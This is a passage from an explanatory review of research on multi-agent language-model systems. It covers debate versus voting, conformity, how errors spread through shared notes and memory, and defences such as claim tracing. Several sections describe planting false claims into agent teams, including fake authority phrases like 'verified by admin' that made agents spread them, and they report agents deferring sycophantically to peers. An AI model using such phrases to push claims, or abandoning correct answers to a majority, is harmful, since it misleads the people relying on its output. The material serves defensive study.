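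The theorem concerns the beliefs of individual agents, and the final vote can behave differently. In the example, one round of debate lowers the vote's accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%, even though the average belief stays at 0.6. This happens because the first answers move all five beliefs in the same direction, and a move towards the wrong answer lowers the vote's accuracy more than an equal move towards the right answer raises it.

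#### What the theorem assumes

An agent in the model counts each peer's answer as one unit of evidence, no matter how good the explanation is. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that agents don't recognise a better argument. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents can.

The proof also requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another's answers, or when every agent rereads only its own. It can fail when agents see different peers. In a ring of four agents, where each reads its own answer and those of its two neighbours, the beliefs can diverge after one round. When the agents differ from the start but all read one another, the group's overall belief can still be a martingale, provided every agent has the same total weight.

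As evidence for the model, Choi and colleagues plot the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describe the lines as essentially flat. Most are, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The plot also seems to begin after the agents had already read one another's answers. Qwen's first plotted value on short calculations is 54.0%, but it averaged 81.4% when answering alone. On GSM8K the corresponding figures are 77.4% and 87.1%. If the plot does begin after that first exchange, it omits the largest changes, which were losses in accuracy. Some of these losses could come from replies that hit the 512-token limit before stating an answer.

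#### Ways to escape it

Debate can improve average belief if right answers are more likely to survive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to make any agent that gave the right answer keep it. With five revisions, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 83%. Like the self-correction experiments that used correct answers to decide when to stop, this result shows how much a perfect checker would help.

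Two other rules don't need the answer key. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. With two revisions, both rules raised the average from about 73% to 76%, but the vote on the first answers scored 76.9%. The rules helped by making debate behave more like the vote, so the improvement is not evidence that the discussion added anything.

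### Ten copies of a small model

The vote in *Debate or Vote* used only the agents' first answers, so the comparison changed both whether agents revised and whether they saw one another's work. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna separated these changes by comparing debating teams with isolated teams, whose agents revised without seeing their peers' work. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in teams of ten copies of the same model, which answered once and then revised twice.

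In the debating teams, each agent saw its nine peers' answers, their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each. A third set of teams read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone would change the results.

The paper calls the isolated condition "self-correction", but that condition also pools ten agents and takes a vote. The experiment therefore compares agents that communicate with agents that don't, and a better result for the isolated team does not show that one agent outperforms ten.

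The next table gives accuracy in per cent and the tokens used per problem. MMLU-Hard consists of multiple-choice questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

| Model and test | One agent, one answer | Debate | Isolated revision | Irrelevant reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
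| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

The isolated teams did better than the debating teams in all six comparisons and used less than half the tokens, though the differences for Llama are not statistically significant. The first row uses 1,017 problems, but the others use only 100 questions each. The significance tests also treat three runs on the same questions as separate evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

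Showing agents real worked solutions to unrelated problems also beat debate in five of the six comparisons. These solutions may have reminded the agents of useful methods, but their peers' reasoning about the actual problem should have helped more.

#### Where the debating teams lost

The table below shows the individual agents' vulnerability and recovery rates under debate, the team's oracle accuracy, and the oracle gap, which is oracle accuracy minus the vote's accuracy. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

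| Model and test | Vulnerability | Recovery | Oracle accuracy | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 64.5 | 5.7 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 48.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 12.9 | 18.9 | 74.3 | 13.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 14.8 | 17.7 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 21.4 | 15.8 | 69.3 | 24.3 |

Ministral's agents agreed less under debate on GSM-Hard than in isolation (42.3% gave the most common answer, compared with 55.2%), so conformity does not explain the model's collapse on that benchmark. In 100 cases, the isolated team solved a problem that the debating team got wrong, and in 56 of these most of the debating agents had started with the right answer. Reading nine other solutions seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning.

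Qwen's result on GSM-Hard is more surprising. Its vulnerability rate was 6.2% in isolation and almost the same under debate, so reading peers' answers broke few additional ones. The average debating agent was even slightly more accurate than the average isolated one, at 56.1% compared with 54.0%. But the isolated team scored higher after the final vote, which added 7.0 points to its score and only 2.7 to the debating team's. Llama's debating agents were also more accurate on average, at 36.9% compared with 32.2%, but its isolated team scored higher after the vote, at 41.0% compared with 39.3%.

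A vote helps when the agents' mistakes differ, but debate makes their answers more alike. Revising after reading everyone else's answers already works much like a vote, so counting the answers afterwards helps less.

On MMLU-Hard, the isolated teams had larger oracle gaps than the debating teams, at 21.0 points for Qwen, 22.7 for Ministral and 41.7 for Llama. This is hard to square with Bertalanič and Fortuna's reading of the gap as a sign that debate makes teams discard right answers. Lucky guesses can raise oracle accuracy, as in the Colombian law test, so a large gap may just mean that the answers are varied.

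The paper also names sycophancy as a cause, meaning that agents abandon their own reasoning for the most common peer answer, and reports rates of up to 85.5%. But an appendix describes the measure as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, whether or not they changed their answer. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's rate was 73.4%, but 73.0% of agents in the isolated team gave the most common answer without seeing it, so a high rate is weak evidence of deference.

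#### Short replies and small models

The agents had very little room to reason. On GSM-Hard, each reply could be at most 350 tokens, and the first prompt asked for no more than four lines. The revision prompt dropped the four-line limit, which may be one reason revision helped so much. Qwen's ten first answers included a correct one on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote among them could have reached the 61.0% that the isolated team scored after revising.

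The token limit also affected the comparison. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of the debating Ministral agents' final replies ran out of space before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced the isolated team's lead from 26.3 points to 3.3. The main results on MMLU-Hard use the higher limit, but those on GSM-Hard don't. Under 1% of answers on GSM-Hard were unreadable, too few to explain Ministral's collapse there, but a higher limit might still have let the agents work through their peers' solutions more fully.

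Other settings had mixed effects:

- Showing Qwen agents two peers instead of nine cut the token cost by more than half and made almost no difference to accuracy.
- Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the isolated Qwen team's score on MMLU-Hard from 66.7% to 60.0%, while the debating team scored 61.7%. The lead of the isolated team on this test may therefore depend on the temperature.
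- Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% in isolation.
- A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% in isolation. The same mixture did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard.

The most important exception is Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, the only reasoning model in the study. On MMLU-Hard, it scored 90.0% with debate, 87.0% with isolated revision and 86.0% with a vote on the first answers. On GSM-Hard, it scored 72.0% with debate and 73.6% with isolated revision. Each test used only 100 questions, but the results are a reason not to assume that findings for older small models apply to models that reason at length.

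### Persuaded, outnumbered or just reconsidering

An agent may change its answer during a debate because a peer's argument was persuasive, because it was outnumbered, or simply because it was prompted again.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the votes of three-agent groups before and after two rounds of debate. The ten groups were different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After debating, all ten did worse on CommonSenseQA, seven did worse on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and four did worse on GSM8K. The largest drop was 12 points on MMLU, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. A group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on the same test.

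Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely to as more peers agreed with them. The agents may have been swayed by how many peers agreed with them. But a right answer that no other agent gives is also more likely to be a lucky guess, which the agent might not repeat on a second attempt even without seeing its peers' answers.

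Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents still gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often, so if they were deferring to one another, the instruction did not stop them.

#### Separating the three causes

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control, in which agents reconsider their answers alone. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048. For 1,040 of these, each agent then reconsidered the same first answer in three separate trials, once alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning.

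Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when reconsidering alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they saw their reasoning too. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when the agents saw their peers' answers, 55% also changed when the agents reconsidered alone, though not necessarily to the same answer.

Hao and colleagues grouped the 5,200 pairs of agent and question by how little it took to change the agent's answer. The table shows the results for the three main groups. Another 1,687 answers never changed, and 143 fit none of these patterns.

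| What changed the answer | Total | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last row comes closest to showing persuasion by reasons. These agents kept their answer when they reconsidered alone and when they saw that others disagreed, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the argument for it. These changes corrected 146 errors and created 166. Showing agents only their peers' answers did better, correcting 349 errors and creating 295.

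But the 487 cases exclude the easier changes. Across all 5,200 pairs, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone, 44.5% with peers' answers and 45.9% with their reasoning. The reasoning must therefore have helped in other cases, perhaps by stopping some agents from adopting a wrong answer that they would have accepted on numbers alone.

Some of the 960 and 487 changes are probably random too, because an agent that kept its answer once when reconsidering alone might have changed it on another try. On another test, GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o's answers to three identical requests differed in 22.4% of comparisons.

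The improvement in individual accuracy did not improve the group's vote. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was 76.2% accurate on the first answers and 77.35% accurate both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read their peers' full reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made 107 group answers right and 107 others wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. This matches the results for Qwen and Llama on GSM-Hard, where debate also improved individual answers but not the vote.

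#### How convincing a wrong argument can be

In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues tested how the presentation of a wrong answer affects whether an agent adopts it. They picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told the agent that it had previously given the right answer, and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reason, 78.2% when the peer added general text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument.

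Two other models were much harder to mislead with the same material. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted 20.0% of the bare wrong answers, 11.8% of those with empty text and 37.2% of those with a false argument. For Qwen3-Plus, the figures were 23.4%, 36.4% and 54.4%. The researchers chose cases where GPT-4o was weak, so the differences between models may be exaggerated, and none of the rates describes an ordinary debate. But all three models were persuaded more often by a specific false argument than by empty text, so models do respond to the content of an argument, even a false one.

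### When most agents start wrong

An agent can learn the right answer from its peers only if at least one of them has it. Hao and colleagues looked at the 1,811 cases in which an agent was wrong at first and did not change its answer when reconsidering alone. No peer had the right answer in 49.2% of these cases, and most peers had it in only 11.3%.

The agents showed some ability to recognise a right answer when one was available. After adjusting for how many peers agreed with an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents adopted a right answer 33.1% of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong one about 24.4% of the time. With reasoning included, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%. This gives the agents an advantage over those in the martingale model, which have no such ability, but a majority can easily overwhelm it.

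To measure the effect of a majority, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer, with 250 trials in each condition.

| Peers with the right answer | Agent's final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6 |
| One of four | 14.0 |
| Two of four | 61.2 |
| Three of four | 89.2 |

One correct agent had almost no influence against three incorrect ones. When most agents give the same answer, the rest tend to adopt it whether or not it is right. Estornell and Liu call this the "tyranny of the majority" in earlier work that Wynn and colleagues cite.

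The martingale model accounts for this too. If four of the five agents in the earlier example happen to start with 400 seats, every agent's belief in 240 falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Their next vote will then be right 31.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% if they had ignored one another and answered afresh. Debates that happen to start with a majority for 240 offset this loss on average, but the agent selling the tickets relies on a single debate and can't count on that average.

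#### Bringing in something new

Debate is more promising if an agent learns something new before the others revise. Suppose one of the five agents opens the venue's website and is then certain to answer 240. The expected number of right answers rises from 3 to 3.4, and the other agents' expected belief in 240 rises from 0.6 to 0.64. Their belief is no longer a martingale, because the new information came from outside the group.

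The improvement is small because the model counts the website as one vote among five. For the lookup to have its full effect, the agent has to share the page itself, since the others can't tell whether a bare "240" is a guess. They also have to treat the page as better evidence than four recollections of a brochure.

Peers' information can help an agent only if the agent doesn't already have it. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models judged whether students' solutions were correct. Every judge had the reference answer from the start, so its peers had no further facts to offer. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration tested.

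Telling agents to think for themselves is not a substitute for new information. Hao and colleagues gave a prompt encouraging independence to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. In this group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers instead used the answer key to select agents that were right but likely to give in, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. The difference was knowing which agents to protect, which requires some way to check the answers.

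## How an error spreads through shared messages and records

A debate lasts only a few rounds, and the agents usually see one another's reasons as well as their answers. On a longer project, agents leave notes, summaries and messages that others read hours or days later, often without the reasons, so a reader can mistake a guess for a checked fact.

### Four entries, one observation

Suppose the first agent planning the conference finds the seat count in an old brochure. It writes, "The 2019 brochure gives 400 seats. Not confirmed with the venue." Later, another agent condenses the planning document and shortens the line to "Hall capacity: 400". The ticketing agent reads this and puts 400 tickets on sale. The catering agent orders 400 lunches based on the ticket count, and a safety agent writes an evacuation plan for 400 people. An agent that then checks the size of the hall finds four entries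 that agree, all of which trace back to the brochure.

| Entry in the document | Where the agent got the number | New observations of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Hall capacity: 400 | The brochure | 1 |
| Tickets on sale: 400 | The capacity entry | 0 |
| Lunches ordered: 400 | The ticket entry | 0 |
| Evacuation plan: 400 people | The capacity entry | 0 |

Suppose the hall has either 240 or 400 seats, equally likely at first, and a source like the brochure is right 80% of the time. If one such source lists 400 seats, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If four independent sources listed 400, the odds would be 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. But the last three entries all derive from the first, so the probability is still 80%. The formula for correlated votes gives the same result, since with a correlation of 1, four entries count as 4/(1 + 3), or one vote.

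The extra entries also make a correction look weak. If an agent opens the venue's website and adds 240, the document has four entries for 400 and one for 240. But the four entries all come from one observation, and the website is a better source than that observation. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of relying on their own information, so later choices add no evidence.

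### What a summary leaves out

The summary caused much of the problem in this example because it kept the number but dropped the explanation of how to check it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested what happens when a model's memory does the same.

In one of the problems, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A planted note lists the cost of the pens as $27 instead of $18, which leads the model to a total of $55. The model then starts a new session with only a short memory of the old one. The user says the pens subtotal is wrong but doesn't give the right figure.

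Neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right total when the memory held only the wrong one. When the memory held the prices and quantities instead, Llama recovered the right total 99% of the time and Grok did every time. Adding neutral text to the memory with the wrong total, so that it was at least as long as the one with the prices and quantities, made no difference.

As Kwon acknowledges, it is unsurprising that a model can't recalculate a total from numbers it doesn't have. But Llama and Grok did worse with a wrong total in memory, without the numbers behind it, than with no memory. Both always declined to answer when the memory was blank, whereas with the wrong total Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%.

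GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 declined in both cases when they could reply in ordinary text. When Kwon made them fill in a field that accepted only a number, they entered the old wrong total 72% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. When their memory was blank, the numbers they guessed for that field never matched the old total. Shared records often contain fields like this, such as the quantity on a catering order.

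Better summaries avoid some of the problem. On the arithmetic problems, later corrections succeeded 38% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B wrote a running summary with the LangChain toolkit, and 88% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it, because Claude kept more of the prices and quantities. A stronger model did not solve the problem for mem0, a system that extracts facts into a searchable store. When Llama wrote mem0's memories, they contained an average of 38 numbers that had not appeared in the original session, which made the few relevant numbers hard to find.

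### How agents respond to repeated claims

The agents in the conference example know nothing about the hall except what they read, but an agent that already knows the right answer should be harder to mislead. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions. They call the result the Mandela effect, after many people's false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

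Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading a conversation in which other agents argued for a wrong answer. In some conversations, the other agents had no special roles. In others, five agents followed a script: one introduced the false answer, another invented details, a third agreed, a fourth endorsed it as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts before giving in. The scripted messages resemble the four entries in the planning document, except that none of them was based on an observation.

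The researchers also tested what remained after the conversation ended. They condensed the conversation into a short summary of beliefs, then asked the question again in a new session with the summary as background. The table shows the vulnerability rate (the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong) for eight of the models when the other agents had no special roles.

| Model | After reading the conversation | After reading only the summary |
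|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.6 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0 | 47.7 |

The summary did less harm than the conversation for 12 of the 13 models, all but Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't contradict Kwon's result, because a summary removes the peers' persuasive arguments and these models could rely on what they had known before the conversation, while Kwon's models had no such knowledge to use once the prices were gone. The median model still lost 40% of its right answers after reading only the summary.

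The scripted roles were usually more persuasive than the plain group. They raised the rate for Claude 4 Sonnet from 15.5% to 35.2% when it read the conversation. But the results for scripted roles after a summary are unreliable, because the paper's figures conflict. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong when it answered alone and reportedly lost only 1.7% of its right answers, which would make its error rate 19.0% at most, but the paper gives 39.3%. The figures for most of the other models have the same problem.

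Xu and colleagues also varied the number of agents, using GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effect of the plain group levelled off at seven agents. The effect of the scripted group peaked at six and then fell, and with nine or more the models did about as well as they had alone. The researchers think the large, coordinated group made the models suspicious, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

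All these rates probably overstate the influence of other agents, because the benchmark has no condition in which a model simply answers the question again. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 37% of its disputed answers when it reconsidered them alone.

### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim moves through a whole team. An agent has adopted the claim if it states it or relies on it, so an order for 400 lunches counts even if it doesn't mention the hall. If s is the probability that an agent has adopted the claim, then after the next round of messages

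new s = (1 − d)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − b × s₁)(1 − b × s₂) …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the probabilities for the agents whose messages this agent reads. The value b is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it on in any one message, and d is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

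In a team where everyone read everyone else's messages, the best-fitting value of b was 0.37, so an agent that reads one message making the claim adopts it with probability 0.37. The probability rises to 1 − 0.63², or 0.60, with two messages and to 0.84 with four. The model treats each message as an independent chance of adoption, even if all four repeat the same brochure.

A small error should grow at first if b × ρ is greater than d. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the communication matrix, which records who reads whom. It is 3 for four agents who all read one another, and about 1.7 for a manager exchanging messages with three workers. It is 0 for a one-way chain because no message returns to an earlier agent.

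The condition therefore never gives a warning for a chain, even though an error can travel the chain's full length. In Xie and colleagues' own one-way chain of five agents, 92% of the agents ended up carrying the planted text. The condition is better read as a warning about loops, where a claim returns to the agent that first made it and looks like confirmation.

The main fit also provides little evidence about how readily agents correct a false claim. To get a clean signal, the researchers tracked a random codeword instead of a claim. The estimates of d were all between 0 and 0.025, but an agent has no reason to reject a meaningless codeword.

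#### Where the error entered and how it was worded

For a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in teams of agents built with six popular frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and LangGraph. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% had. The teams included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

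But the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models normally treat as authoritative. Separate experiments inserted false claims through ordinary messages and documents instead. A plain false claim rarely reached the final product; the highest rate was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on maths and logic tasks. When the same kind of claim cited an invented source, with a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

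How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In LangGraph, a claim that started with the manager spread to every agent, while one that started with a worker spread to only 9.7% of agents. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A worker's claim doesn't reach the rest of the team if the manager doesn't repeat it, but the manager's own mistakes go to everyone.

Xie and colleagues argue that errors are harder to correct late, an effect they call consensus inertia. Their evidence is that agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when the researchers intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. A longer delay leaves more to clean up, as one would expect, but this doesn't show that agents become less willing to accept a correction.

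### Errors that everyone reads

An error in one agent's notes is less dangerous if the others can still see the original evidence. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put a factual error either in the input that the agents shared or in one agent's input only, and compared the results. They tested three Qwen models of 9 to 122 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents worked in six workflows, including a one-way sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely.

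An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Part of this gap arises because a shared error reaches many agents directly, without one agent influencing another. The smaller figure therefore better reflects how much damage an error does by spreading through messages.

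A difference in the agents' evidence may explain why this result differs from the near-total spread in Xie and colleagues' experiment. In the Wikipedia task, the other agents could compare the false claim with a correct version of the input. The outdated data-source notice gave agents no comparable way to check it. A shared planning document is more like the second case once a summary has replaced the original notes, because every agent reads the false figure and none has the notes to check it against.

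#### Predicting which workflows pass errors on

Yu and colleagues also built a model called REPA to predict how strongly a workflow responds to an error. For each agent, it estimates how much of an error in earlier messages reaches the agent's input and how much of that appears in the agent's output. It then combines these estimates along every path to the final answer.

In a simplified example, a researcher's report contains 0.8 of an original error, and an analyst who reads the report passes on half of that, or 0.4. An editor reads both documents and weights the report by 0.5 and the analysis by 0.6. The final text contains 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.64 of the error. If the editor read only the analysis, this would fall to 0.24. Each factor reduces the error if it is below 1 and amplifies it if it is above 1. The real model applies the same calculation to four kinds of error at once, including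 factual errors and irrelevance.

REPA ranked the test conditions well. Its predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the steps in between. It was much worse at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

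With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but cut the accuracy of a workflow with rounds of feedback only from 34% to 28%. This difference comes from one model on one set of questions, and the results don't provide a general ranking of safe and unsafe workflows.

#### Does talking make it worse?

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of communication. The agents all tried to answer correctly, but some had read a false passage. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and the questions covered common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge.

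A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and filler usually lowered it by no more than 6. Whether the writing resembled a rumour, propaganda or clickbait made little difference.

The researchers then compared three debating agents with three that voted without communicating. The same number of agents in each team had read the false passage. With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Debate gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the two correct agents, who could otherwise have outvoted it.

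When two or three agents were misinformed, the debating teams often did better, by as much as 24 points when the debate also ended in a vote. A vote produces the wrong answer when most voters share the error. Discussion gives an agent that was not misled by the passage a chance to persuade the others, although Llama did not benefit on the common-sense questions.

The misinformed agents did more harm because they disagreed with the others more often, which gave them more chances to change another agent's answer. They were not especially persuasive, since an agent that disagreed with a misinformed peer was no more likely to adopt that peer's answer than the answer of any other peer it disagreed with.

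True information could spread further than false information. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on general-knowledge questions, where GLM showed no difference. These models often knew enough to recognise which passage was right, whereas agents reading about an unfamiliar conference hall lack that knowledge.

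### What several agents add to the problem

A lone agent can make most of these mistakes too. It can write "Hall capacity: 400" on Monday and be misled by its own note on Thursday. Kwon's experiments used one model and its own memory, and the wrong total still became impossible to correct once the prices were gone. Kwon also reports that when each memory feeds the next, one such error affects a growing number of later steps.

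The false figure looks better supported when several agents have recorded it. An agent that knows it wrote all four entries can discount them, but entries under four agents' names look like four opinions. Agents in the AI Village came to trust a false contact list in this way. The difference is smaller if the lone agent starts each session with no memory of writing the entries.

A team can also do more damage before anyone notices the error, because the tickets, lunches and evacuation plan can all go ahead at the same time. But a team has more chances to bring in outside information. The safety agent might ask the fire service for the legal limit and learn that it is 240.

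In Tsui's experiments, models corrected errors in a user's message much more often than errors in their own replies. A second agent might therefore catch errors the first agent missed, because it receives the first agent's text as input. A single agent that opens its old notes in a new session also receives them as input, so this benefit doesn't require a second agent.

Measuring what the extra agents contribute would require giving one agent and a team the same planted error, number of steps and kind of record. Yu and colleagues tested single agents, but each answered in one call and had no notes to reread. Becker and colleagues held exposure to the false passage constant, but they compared two kinds of team rather than a team with a single agent. These studies also relied mainly on planted errors, so they show how far an error can spread but not how often agents would write one in normal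 work.

### What links, dates and claim tracing can repair

The obvious remedy is to record where each claim came from and which other entries it relies on (its provenance). If every entry in the planning document linked to its source, all four would lead to the 2019 brochure, and a reader would count them as one observation. An agent that found the right figure could also follow the links in the other direction to correct the tickets, lunches and evacuation plan.

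Xie and colleagues built a similar system that intercepts each message, splits it into individual claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that the record supports and sends contradictions back to the agent for correction. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the system either lets it through with an uncertainty label or first checks it using GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

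The table compares three versions of this system with other defences, with results averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. "Clean" means the final product did not contain the planted claim.

| Defence | Clean results (%) | Clean and usable (%) | Tokens per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32 | 32 | 12,749 |
| Claim tracing, unknown claims only labelled | 89 | 88 | 21,227 |
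| Claim tracing, checks on central agents' unknown claims | 93 | 91 | 30,844 |
| Claim tracing, checks on all unknown claims | 94 | 93 | 57,610 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79 | 11 | 19,902 |
| Control of which agent may act next | 76 | 16 | 13,323 |

The 32% and 89% figures are for self-review and the lightest version of claim tracing. In a separate test with no defence, only 2.2% of results were clean. The last two defences kept out many false claims, but they usually also stopped the team from finishing its work.

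Finding false claims was not enough on its own, since only 3.1% of results were clean when the system could no longer block claims or send them back. Without the step that splits messages into separate claims, 40% of results were clean, though this varied widely between runs. No test removed only the record of where claims came from, so it is unclear how much that record contributed beyond the checking and blocking.

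The system also needs reliable information to compare claims with. In the conference example, "Hall capacity: 400" would contradict nothing in the record if it were the first entry about the hall. The lightest version would label it unknown and pass it on. A stricter version would look up the capacity in its knowledge base, which helps only if someone has put the right number there.

#### Links to the source

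A link to the source lets a reader correct a claim only if the source still exists and the reader opens it. Copying the source into a note also works, but only if all of it fits. In Kwon's tests, corrections succeeded 88% of the time when the note held the full list of prices, and never when part of the list had been cut off. The model may not detect missing items unless the note records how many there should be.

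Searching the old conversation is a poor substitute for a direct link. Even when Kwon searched specifically for the original items and quantities, corrections succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 97% when a note kept them. The conversation had stated the prices once and then repeated the wrong total many times, so the search tended to find the repetitions. Someone searching the planning document for "hall capacity" could have the same trouble finding the brochure.

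The stated source of a claim can also be false. The phrase "verified by admin" made agents far more likely to spread a planted claim, and Song's fresh reviewer missed invented author names in a bibliography. In Kwon's tests, a fabricated source usually swayed Llama-3.1-8B, while frontier models largely resisted it. It is therefore safer to have the software record which page an agent opened, and when, than to rely on the agent's own account of what it checked.

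A genuine link can lead to a bad source. If the brochure has always been wrong, a perfect record of its use only shows that every agent relied on it. Correcting the figure requires evidence from another source. Yu and colleagues found that giving retrieved documents to one well-chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval, while using 16% more tokens. This was often nearly as good as giving the documents to every agent, and used far fewer tokens.

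#### Expiry dates and warnings

An expiry date prompts an agent to recheck facts that change, such as the number of unsold tickets, instead of relying on last week's figure. It could also have drawn attention to the age of the 2019 brochure. But it can't identify a number that was already wrong when the agent wrote it. An old figure also looks new if it is copied into the lunch order under today's date, so a copied claim should keep the date of the original observation.

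A general warning can help when agents already know enough to judge a claim. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable, which recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the team voted. When the information was true, the warning did not significantly lower accuracy under voting. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely on its own knowledge, which cut the share of right answers lost to the plain group from 46.0% to 17.8%.

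Too much distrust also causes errors. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on examples of resisting false claims, it became so dismissive that it lost 38.5% of its right answers even when all its peers gave the correct one. Training on a mixture that also included helpful peers reduced this to 1.1%, while the model still resisted most of the false claims. A warning can only make the ticketing agent doubt the 400, and the agent still has to contact the venue for a better number.

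## Long-running agents that share chat and documents

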